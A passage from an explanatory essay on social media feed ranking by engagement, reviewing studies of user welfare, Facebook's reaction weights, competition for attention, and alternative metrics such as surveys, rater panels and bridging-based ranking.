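But the new ranking also removed tweets from the other side. If a Democrat answered "no" to a tweet attacking Democrats and "yes" to one attacking Republicans, the ranking would hide the first and keep the second. Milli and colleagues found that nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing tweets that were hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They also tested a variant that settled ties in favour of the less hostile tweet. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

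Nobody used these re-ranked timelines, so the exercise can't show whether people would have been happier with them over time or would have used Twitter less. Half of the tweets came from Twitter's own ranking, and a platform choosing from thousands of tweets might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% in that survey.

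### Newer audits of X

The platform, now called X, has changed a great deal since February 2023, including its code, so Milli's figures may not describe the present feed. Even in 2023 the algorithm was only one influence on what people saw. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit from the 2022 midterm elections, found that the algorithm's effects on political content were small compared with the differences between groups of users who followed different accounts.

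*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used data from 715 American users in September and October 2024 to compare people's own values, such as caring, tradition and security, with the values that a language model detected in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

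Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that didn't, presumably because people reply to argue. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, a post with a 2% chance of a reply outranks one with a 50% chance of a like, if nothing else differs. But only about 7% of the recorded responses were replies, and Epstein and colleagues had 961 labelled responses from 149 people, so this explanation needs a larger test. A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that people disliked the posts, because someone who cares about tradition may enjoy reading about people who break it.

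A randomised trial from 2023 comes closer to testing whether more use leaves people better off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 active users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being. The rise in engagement was small, so any effect on well-being may have been too small to detect, but the trial provides no evidence that a more engaging feed is better for its users.

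### Time people would rather not spend

A person who uses an app exactly as much as they want to has no reason to pay for a tool that restricts it. In a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered such a tool to a randomly chosen group (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). All the participants installed software that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The chosen group could also set daily limits, which took effect the next day and which they usually couldn't override immediately.

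Participants received no payment for setting limits, but 78% set ones that actually restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid randomly chosen people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Over three weeks, their use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it was still 19 minutes a day lower for the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, so using them less now makes people want them less later.

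The total effect is larger than 22 minutes because app use is a habit, and using the apps less one day makes it easier to use them less the next. When the economists included this in a model, they estimated that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less a day if they had no problems with self-control. That estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to cost, though most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

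The average also hides big differences between users. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. If an app's average use goes up by five minutes, the company can't tell from that number whether the extra time came from people who wanted to spend it.

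People may still be better off with the apps than without them. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across American users. It also cites estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. If those estimates are right, real users seem to keep much more of the benefit than users in the invented example above, who lost all of it once a third of the posts were unwanted.

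Far more people used these limits than switched on Instagram's break reminder. One reason may be that Allcott and colleagues helped participants set limits that matched their own ideal amount of use. The researchers think the effect would have been smaller without that help. Their volunteers were also adults who had agreed to let researchers monitor their phones.

### What happens when people quit

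In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied people who left Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They first asked 2,743 users how much money they would need to do this, and 61% asked for less than $102. They paid a randomly chosen group of those users to deactivate their accounts and compared them with the others in that 61%.

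Leaving freed up an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 54th percentile. The increase was between a quarter and two-fifths of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help and group training. About 80% said the break had been good for them. People who left also knew less about the news, and their views on political issues were less polarised.

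Yet the typical user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for those four weeks, and the average was $180. After a month without it, the price people asked for another four weeks fell by 14% at most, a much smaller drop than we would expect if they had simply been mistaken about how much they needed Facebook. So people were slightly better off without Facebook according to the survey, even though the prices they asked imply that they lost something valuable.

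Allcott and colleagues don't claim to know which measure is right. People want things besides feeling good, such as knowing what is going on, and the loss of news knowledge shows that they gave something up. But other studies have found that researchers can easily influence the prices people name. The trial also left out everyone who wanted $102 or more, who may get the most from Facebook.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a later and much larger trial, run before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of participants to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Both groups knew they were in a study about quitting, which makes it less likely that people reported feeling better just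 because they thought they should.

An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, but the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

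Phone records showed that people who gave up Facebook moved most of that time to other apps, and people who gave up Instagram moved all of it. The Instagram trial therefore compared Instagram with other apps. If someone replaces Instagram with TikTok, we can't learn much from her mood about how she would have felt if she had put her phone away.

### Staying because everyone else is there

People may also demand a high price to leave an app because leaving alone would cut them off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. If other students stayed on, participants wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks and $47 to deactivate Instagram. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of students across the university, including the participant's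 own. The average user was willing to *pay* $28 to have this done on TikTok and $10 on Instagram.

Much of the $59 that a student wants for leaving TikTok may be compensation for being the only one who isn't there, though the usual method counts all of it as value the student gets from the app. A student can therefore use an app every day, refuse a fair sum to give it up, and still wish that it didn't exist, which usage data would not show.

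This result concerns students, whose social lives overlap unusually closely, and a break of four weeks. People also find it harder to judge what a campus without TikTok would be like than what a month without it would be like for them alone. Even so, the result weakens the evidence for large estimates of what platforms are worth to their users, to the extent that those estimates come from asking individuals how much they would have to be paid to quit alone.

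### The case for trusting behaviour

In *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), the economist Tom Cunningham gives several reasons not to dismiss engagement. He reports that in experiments, engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1–9% more daily users in the long run than chronological feeds, and time spent is at least 10% higher. If the ranked feed were much worse for people, one might expect more of them to leave. In the Kleinberg model they wouldn't leave until the benefit was gone, but that model doesn't include rival apps they could switch to.

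Surveys don't always favour better content either. In Cunningham's experience, people's answers to most questions about posts are highly correlated with their engagement, and they often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Platforms that hoped users would ask for less offensive content have often been disappointed. A reader who enjoys a false story about a politician may click on it, share it and say in a survey that it was useful. If so, the survey won't correct the mistake of treating her engagement as a sign that she benefited.

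People may also give answers that make them look good, but that probably isn't the main explanation for the Twitter results. The participants' answers amounted to asking for fewer tweets from the other side while accepting just as much hostility towards it, and someone trying to impress a researcher would be unlikely to ask for that.

Cunningham himself agrees that engagement is a poor guide to some kinds of quality. He compares it to selling apples by how they look, which would fill shops with apples that look delicious but have little taste. Engagement works well when people can judge quality on the spot, as they can with jokes and pictures but not with factual claims.

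### The dispute over harm

Users could also be worse off in ways that surveys about individual posts would not detect. In 2020 Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the presidential election. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham, but the researchers detected no change in political attitudes or polarisation. This is strong evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement quickly makes individual users more extreme, or that removing it would quickly make them less extreme.

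A trial that turns the algorithm off can miss effects it has already had. In the 2023 trial on X, turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, while turning it off didn't change them. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Neither change affected polarisation. Trials that change only a few people's feeds also can't measure how ranking affects what people post. If a Polish party attacks its rivals because the algorithm rewards attacks, people with chronological feeds will see the attacks too.

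The most heated dispute is about teenagers. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* proposes that feeds learn to show adolescents idealised bodies and lifestyles because envy and comparison produce predictable reactions, and that repeated exposure makes them feel worse. Reviews of many studies consistently find that heavier users of digital platforms have poorer mental health. But unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their 2020 data, they got estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions when checked against the trial.

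Some evidence does point to a causal effect on young people. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health worsened as Facebook arrived at their colleges in 2004 and 2005. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so a ranking algorithm can't have caused the decline. In the 2020 trial, the improvement from leaving Instagram seemed to occur mainly among women aged 18 to 24, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

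Allcott's trials all studied adults, so they don't show what happens to a 13-year-old. On a different index, young people's emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022, about nine times the improvement from leaving Instagram in 2020. This ratio can't be used to estimate Instagram's share of the decline, because the participants gave it up for only five weeks longer than the comparison group, spent the time on other apps, and had friends who were still using it.

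## Is the metric the cause, or are profit and competition?

The states that sued Meta had a simpler explanation than drift. Lecher (2026) reports in *Meta to pay $17 billion* that they alleged Meta knew its products could damage children's mental health and kept promoting them even as its own research showed harm. Meta denied the allegations. If the states were right, Meta's leaders did not mistake the metric for the company's purpose. Advertisers pay for attention, so Meta wanted as much of it as possible, and time spent measured that goal rather well.

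Competition or users' own preferences could also be the cause. Meta's leaders may have wanted a gentler product but feared losing users to rivals such as TikTok. Or users may like the product as it is, in which case the metric accurately reflected what people want and the critics are mistaken about it.

### What each explanation predicts

| | Internal warnings | A fix that costs no engagement | A fix that costs engagement | A company that lives on subscriptions |
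|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Change little, because no target reflects them | Waits for years, because it is nobody's goal | Fails the launch rule, and nobody weighs the harm | Has the same problem if it judges teams on use |
| Profit | Leaders read them and weigh the harm against revenue | Ships quickly | Leaders knowingly refuse it | Mostly avoids the problem |
| Rivals | Leaders agree but say they can't act alone | Ships quickly | Leaders refuse it unless rivals do the same | Has the problem if it competes for people's time |
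| User demand | Reflect the tastes of staff more than those of users | Ships if users like it | Leaders refuse it, and users would too | Offers much the same product |

Many of these predictions overlap, so one case rarely shows which explanation is right. The best test of drift is whether a company turns down a fix that would cost it nothing, because a company that knows exactly what it is doing has no reason to refuse.

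### Five points for an angry face

In 2017 Facebook's ranking software began counting each of five emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", as five likes. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, traced the change through internal documents. People had been posting and talking less on the site, and Facebook took an emoji as a sign of stronger feeling than a like because choosing one takes an extra step. One employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

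The weight then fell in steps:

| Worth in likes | Angry | Love and sad | Haha and wow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the newspaper's headline implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five reactions began with the same weight. This is fair and counts against the idea that Facebook set out to promote anger. In a public reply to a user, Zuckerberg encouraged people to click "angry" on things they disliked, which would have led the software to show them more of the same.

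In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that Facebook had chosen not to value some emotions less than others. Colleagues had called anger a "core human emotion" and said that protests against corrupt regimes may depend on it. The recorded reason for dropping the plan was therefore a reluctance to rank emotions, not a loss of engagement.

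When Facebook finally set the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one document, their level of activity didn't change.

The fix may have had so little downside because "angry" clicks were relatively rare. In 2020 users made about 429 million of them a week, compared with 11 billion "love" clicks and 63 billion likes. At five points for each "angry" or "love" and one for each like, the angry clicks would have earned about 2 billion points, less than 2% of the total for all three. But they were concentrated on some of the worst posts.

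So part of the damage apparently earned Facebook nothing, yet it continued for about three years after the first warning. That counts against the view that the company knowingly accepted harm in exchange for money. Still, managers couldn't be sure the fix would cost nothing until they tried it, and a manager who cared only about profit might also have delayed if he expected a loss or a political dispute.

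Oremus has said the bigger story is how arbitrary early choices made for business reasons harden into the status quo. Techdirt objected that Facebook kept changing the weight. But the people who wanted to lower it needed years of research, while the original weight of five was based on a plausible guess about what an extra click meant.

Another fault in the same documents looks even more like an accident. When Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's ranking score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion, so a post could lose half its score and still top anyone's feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. It is hard to see who would have wanted this safety measure to fail.

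Other weights did have a clear business purpose. Facebook wanted people to stream live video, so it let the weight for live video go as high as 600, which helped some poor-quality videos spread extremely fast. It lowered the cap to 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

### Fixes that cost something

In late 2020 Facebook staff learned that users considered many of the most viral posts "bad for the world". They trained software to recognise such posts and rank them lower. According to an internal post leaked to The New York Times, the results were good except for a fall in sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. That fall "motivated us to try a different approach", and executives shelved the original version.

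This fits Zuckerberg's condition in April 2020 that a fix must not reduce MSI much, and the refusal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default. In all three cases, staff had identified a problem and proposed a remedy, and the company rejected it because people would use the product less. Profit explains this better than drift does. User demand also explains part of it, since people opened Facebook less often when it showed them fewer of these posts. But users had themselves called the posts bad for the world, so their behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

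Executives don't always choose engagement. In 2023 Adam Mosseri said that Threads, Meta's rival to X, would do nothing to encourage politics and hard news. He argued that any extra engagement or revenue was "not at all worth the scrutiny", the negativity or the risks. An executive might say that to protect the company's long-term interests, but not if engagement were the only goal. However, "long-term interests" can explain almost any decision, including the opposite one, so the profit explanation is testable only if it refers to something narrower, such as revenue over the next few years.

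### Pressure from rivals

Competition usually helps customers because companies have to offer something better than their rivals do. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2022) show how competition for attention can harm them instead. In their model, a person decides which apps to join and then divides limited time between them. Addictive features make an app less worth joining, but they make each extra minute on it more tempting once someone has joined. The apps are free and earn money from the time people spend on them.

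One of the formulas that fits their assumptions, with *h* for hours spent on an app and *d* for its addictiveness, is:

benefit from an app = 1 − e^(−(h − d))

Here addictiveness works like drug tolerance, since a higher *d* means the person needs more hours to get the same benefit. This example gives the person two hours a day for apps and leaves out other uses of that time.

| | Addictiveness of each app | Hours on each app | Total benefit to the user |
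|---|---|---|---|
| One app without a rival | 0 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Two apps that agree to avoid addictive features | 0 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Two apps that compete | 0.51 | 1 | 0.77 |

The lone app already gets both hours, so it has nothing to gain from addictive features. Two competing apps each add such features to take time from the other, and stop only when the user would be just as well off dropping one of the apps. Each ends up with an hour, as it would have without the features, and the user is worse off than with a single app. If only one app removed its addictive features, its share would fall from 60 minutes to about 45.

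The result depends on time being scarce. If people have plenty of time, an app without rivals can become very addictive before they give it up, and competition then improves matters. Ichihashi and Kim also assume that users foresee the addictive features and can decide not to join, which is hard for a 13-year-old to do.

They find that when addictive features cost money to build, competing platforms can build more of them than is good for their own profits. The platforms would then all earn more if they cut back together. Meta's settlement with the states partly follows this logic, since about $5 billion of it depends on rivals accepting similar terms. Keller calls this a bounty for imposing rules on competitors and has found no precedent for it.

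An offer that large suggests that Meta cares what its rivals are allowed to do. But any company would like its competitors to face the same limits, whatever the reason for its own past behaviour. Competition from TikTok can't explain the earliest decisions either, because TikTok launched in the United States in August 2018, after Facebook had chosen the five points for reactions and MSI. Facebook had other rivals then, including YouTube and Snapchat, but the memos about the angry reaction record worries about emotions and politics, not about losing users to those rivals.

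### Netflix and sleep

Advertising may not be the root of the problem, because a company that charges a flat monthly fee can also compete for its customers' time. In April 2017 Netflix carried no advertisements, so an extra hour of viewing brought in no extra money directly. Yet its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told analysts that people get addicted to a show and stay up late, and that "we're competing with sleep, on the margin". The essay *Engagement is an antimetric* (2020) quotes the remark as a sign that engagement is a poor proxy for value at Netflix too. Digital TV Europe's *Netflix discusses 'YouTube envy' and faith programming* reports that in the same interview Hastings admitted to "YouTube envy" because YouTube's viewing figures were so much larger.

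Netflix had a financial reason to care about viewing time, because people who watch a lot are presumably less likely to cancel. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and has a 5% chance of cancelling each month. On average, the subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200. If more viewing cuts that chance to 4%, the average rises to 25 months and $250. But once a subscriber is sure to renew, further viewing adds no revenue, whereas a company that sells advertisements can earn money from every extra hour.

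This makes subscriptions a partial remedy. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that earn money only from a price unrelated to use choose no addictive features. Real subscription revenue still depends partly on use, because use affects whether people renew. Subscriptions may also create other problems. The model in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021) implies that platforms funded by subscriptions use content moderation more sparingly than those funded by advertising.

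Hastings was talking to investors, perhaps half in jest, and his remark doesn't show that Netflix ever turned down a feature that would have helped people sleep. *Engagement is an antimetric* adds that "Netflix got its wish", citing a rise in the share of working American adults who slept too little, from 30.9% in 2010 to 35.6% in 2018. Much else changed in those years, so the rise isn't evidence that Netflix was responsible.

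### How silent was it?

Meta has described its purpose differently to different audiences. It offers advertisers engagement, while in public statements it stresses healthy public debate and the wellbeing of users. One section of the filing for its 2012 stock market listing promoted the company's reach of more than 800 million monthly users to advertisers. The same filing included a letter in which Zuckerberg said he hoped to strengthen "how people relate to each other".

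Sociologists call it *decoupling* when an organisation adopts policies to satisfy outsiders but carries on its everyday work as before. Instagram's "Project Daisy", a trial of hiding the public count of likes, looks like an example. Hiding the count didn't make teenagers' experience more positive, but Instagram launched the feature anyway. Executives had written that the press and parents would see it as a sign "that Instagram cares about its users". If all of Meta's wellbeing work were like this, the company could not have drifted from its stated values, because it would never have followed them.

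But Meta also hired people who took that work seriously, and they wrote many of the memos that later leaked. The stated value guided their decisions, at least until their proposals reached someone with a different target. So there may be no single answer to whether "Meta" held the value. The leaked memos probably also make the conflict look bigger than it was, since people seldom write memos about launches that everyone was happy with.

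A chief executive who has received a warning and set a condition for acting on it has made an explicit decision. Some staff also seem to have known how their work would look to the public. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* (2026) reports that George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that colleagues routinely marked documents as confidential legal advice if the company wouldn't want the public to see them. This is one former employee's account, and Meta hadn't publicly responded.

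Yet Volichenko also described how a value can fade without anyone lying. Meta's lawyer asked him whether the company's announcement about the break reminder had been a sham. He said it was accurate and the team had reached its goal, but "I just did not think it was an ambitious enough goal." A team that meets an easy target can truthfully report success even if hardly any teenagers use the tool.

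Deliberate choice by leaders and gradual drift among their staff can therefore happen together. Leaders pick the target and reject the few costly exceptions that reach them, while everyone else makes many small decisions that no leader reviews. Facebook says its software can use more than 10,000 signals to rank a post. Until 2020, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and Zuckerberg probably never weighed that against the aim of bringing people closer together.

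Arturo Béjar testified that Zuckerberg fostered a culture of growth over child safety, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). If so, Zuckerberg's preference became a habit among employees who never heard his reasons for it.

### Which remedy fits which cause

The remedy for drift is better information. A company can look for fixes that involve no trade-off, like the one for angry reactions, and it can require someone to justify old weights as well as new ones. This would do little about the decisions that leaders made knowingly, because they already had the information.

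If profit is the cause, stopping the harm requires making it cost the company more than it earns, or changing how the company earns its money. Many people compared Meta's settlement to the 1998 settlement in which cigarette companies agreed to pay US states more than $200 billion. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, thinks the comparison is poor, partly because Meta's algorithms collect data about users and keep evolving. Cigarettes change little from year to year, but a platform can replace a banned feature with a new one that has the same effect.

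Where the pressure comes from rivals, rules need to bind all the large platforms at once. Ichihashi and Kim also consider limiting how long people can use the platforms, similar to the two-hour limit in Meta's settlement. With less time to compete for, companies may have less reason to make their products addictive. In the two-app example, cutting the user's time from two hours to one lowers each app's addictiveness from 0.51 to 0.17. The user's benefit still falls, from 0.77 to 0.56, but only because the user in the example has nothing else to do with the free hour.

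If users already have what they want, the best policy may be to offer them optional tools and otherwise leave the product alone. Instagram's figures don show whether teenagers already have what they want. Hardly any of them turned on the break reminder while it was optional. Instagram later made it and other restrictions the default, and in 2025 Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept them on. But anyone under 16 needs a parent's consent to turn the restrictions off, so the 97% includes teenagers who would have turned them off if they could.

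## What can a platform optimise instead, and has it worked?

A company that no longer trusts time spent as a measure of success still needs a metric for its teams and ranking software to raise. It can ask users about individual posts, pay people to judge the feed, wait months before deciding whether a change worked, or favour posts that opposing groups both like. Platforms and outside researchers have tried all of these. Several worked, but companies seem to have kept mostly the ones that also increased use.

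### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

Facebook Reels, Meta's feed of short videos, uses a method similar to YouTube's star ratings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that in randomly chosen sessions, users see one question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranking system then moves videos up a little if their predicted answers are high and down if they are low.

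Only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching a user's interests did match, according to users' own answers. The new model raised this to 63.2%, so more than a third of its matches are still wrong. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks viewers a more direct question: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. A million views produce fewer than 100 answers. These would have little effect on a ranking model trained on all the data together, because clicks and watch time would swamp them. Kuaishou's engineers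 therefore trained a separate part of the model on the answers and used it to slightly adjust the main ranking. In a seven-day test on two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent.

The improvement appears in real users' answers, not just in a model's predictions. But both companies ask about single videos, and a user can find that every video matches her interests and still wish she had stopped an hour ago. Kuaishou's question also appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it.

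Li and colleagues checked their survey by confirming that people who said they were satisfied with a video also watched and interacted with it more than usual. This is a sensible test of whether people answer carefully, but a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and in this check disagreement counts against the survey. The researchers also list time in the app among their measures of user satisfaction.

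The predictions are also weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. If both follow a bell curve, the video with the best prediction out of 100 is on average only 0.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, while the video that is actually best is about 2.5 standard deviations better.

Outsiders can't easily flood a survey that appears at random, which makes it harder to game than likes or comments. The company can game it more easily, because it chooses the wording. Participants in the workshop had found that answers differed greatly depending on whether people were asked if they like a post or if it is "good for the world". Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. That is a reasonable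 way to pick a question, but a company could also compare questions to find one that makes its feed look good.

### Paying people to judge the feed

Edwin Chen worked at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter before founding Surge AI, which sells human ratings. In *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?*, Chen asks why companies that put so much work into counting active users had no dashboards for their broader goals.

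On the Surge AI blog, he proposes turning the stated value into a question for raters. If Facebook wants to bring people closer to friends and family, it could show raters the top five posts in their own feeds and ask how much closer each post made them feel. The scale would run from "horrible" (the rater wants to unfriend the person) to "amazing" (the rater wants to phone them). Facebook could then compare two ranking formulas by showing each one's results to 1,000 raters, and launch the one that scored higher.

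Surge AI had 100 raters score posts in Facebook's feed on a scale from "horrible" (−2) to "amazing" (+2). The average was 0.47, about halfway between "neutral" and "pretty good". The trial didn't compare this feed with one ranked by a different formula, so it shows that people can rate posts this way, but not that ranking by their ratings would improve the feed. The individual ratings are encouraging, though. One rater gave "amazing" to a photo of a friend going through chemotherapy, which suggests that ranking by this score wouldn't simply fill the feed with cheerful posts.

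Chen prefers trained raters to ordinary users, partly because only certain kinds of people answer surveys. He writes that he often worked on recommendation systems where the team deliberately made the algorithm worse and satisfaction in the user survey went up. Trained raters avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the platform's users and may follow 50 pages of guidelines that most users would never read. A team judged on the top five posts could perfect those and neglect the rest. Chen's company would profit if platforms adopted his method.

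Facebook has paid for similar judgements. MarTech's *Facebook’s Human News Feed Raters Are Now Working Worldwide* describes a "feed quality panel" of about 600 ordinary users, later extended to other countries, who gave daily feedback on their feeds. Chris Cox, the company's product chief, says in MarTech's *Facebook Is Using Humans To Improve News Feed Quality* that "you can only get so far by looking at online behaviors", but that asking people is slow and expensive. Chen's proposal goes further by making the ratings a company goal and a launch rule.

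### Waiting longer

Some bad changes look good in an ordinary launch test only because the test ends too soon. Facebook kept one group of users on a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality posts such as clickbait. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than everyone else after two years.

Google found a similar delay with advertising. Suppose that adding a third advertisement to a page of search results immediately raises ad clicks by 20%. Over the next three months, people learn that the ads are seldom useful and become 25% less likely to click on any. Clicks are then at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 of their original level, a fall of 10%.

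In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured the learning separately by giving two groups different advertising for months and then showing both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had learned earlier. They also devised a way to track this learning as it happened, by comparing people who had seen the new version for weeks with people who saw it for one day.

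Each study took about three months, so Google used the results to build a formula that predicts the long-term effect from short-term data. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind that account, Hohnhold and colleagues found that people's willingness to click depended on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for both users and the business.

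Fewer ads don't always make a product more valuable to its users. In a nine-year experiment, Facebook showed no ads in the feed to a random group of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Meta, offered users with and without ads money to deactivate their accounts, as in the earlier quitting studies. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports no significant difference, across 53,083 users, in how much the two groups valued Facebook. This is compatible with Google's finding, because Google measured something narrower, people's willingness to click on ads.

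Facebook also spent a year sending some users only a few notifications, favouring those it expected people to rate 5 out of 5. Visits fell at first and then slowly recovered. By the end of the year, according to a post by Meta staff quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), these users were more satisfied and used Facebook more than before.

Instagram found another reason to send fewer notifications. Meta (2022) explains that software sent a daily digest to the users it predicted would click on it. Many of the digests went to very active users, whose clicks counted as successes even though they would have seen the same stories anyway.

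A longer test measures use more accurately, but it still measures only use. It could even make a habit-forming feature look better, because habits take time to develop. A company that wants to know whether people are glad to be using its product after a year has to ask them then.

### Guardrails and how to get past them

A guardrail metric lets a team keep its main target while limiting the damage from pursuing it. In an example from an AlgoMaster tutorial, a team stops a notification test if unsubscribes rise, even if more people return to the app in the short term. This works well because unsubscribing is a clear sign of annoyance and the app records every case.

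Guardrails based on surveys are easier to get past. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, a new feature will lower that share by two points, and the launch rule blocks a feature only if the test detects a fall. A test with 20,000 survey answers in each group would almost certainly detect the fall, but one with 500 would detect it only about 17% of the time. A team in a hurry can pass by running a small test, without hiding anything. A stricter rule would require the team to show that any fall is smaller than, say, one point, so that an inconclusive result from a small test counts against the launch.

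### Posts that both sides approve of

*Bridging-based ranking* favours posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of another. If the groups are equally large, the first post has higher average approval (50% against 42.5%). If the platform instead ranks each post by its approval in the group that likes it less, the second post ranks higher (40% against 10%).

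Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study, which found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying and more helpful, respectful language. Twitter used the same idea in Birdwatch, later called Community Notes, to choose which notes to attach to misleading tweets. Notes supported by people who usually disagree were rated more helpful and were better at correcting false information.

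Factual notes suit this method because readers on both sides can check them. The method is harder to apply to a whole feed, because an accurate report that embarrasses one party may get little approval from that party's supporters and would then be ranked low. Publishers could also switch to uncontroversial posts such as pet photos, or set up fake accounts that pose as members of the other side.

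### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test of such ideas. The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X from before the 2024 American presidential election until early 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feed or one of five alternatives. The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

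| Alternative ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | No clear change |
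| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with political posts that a language model expected both parties to value | No clear change |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | −0.044 SD |

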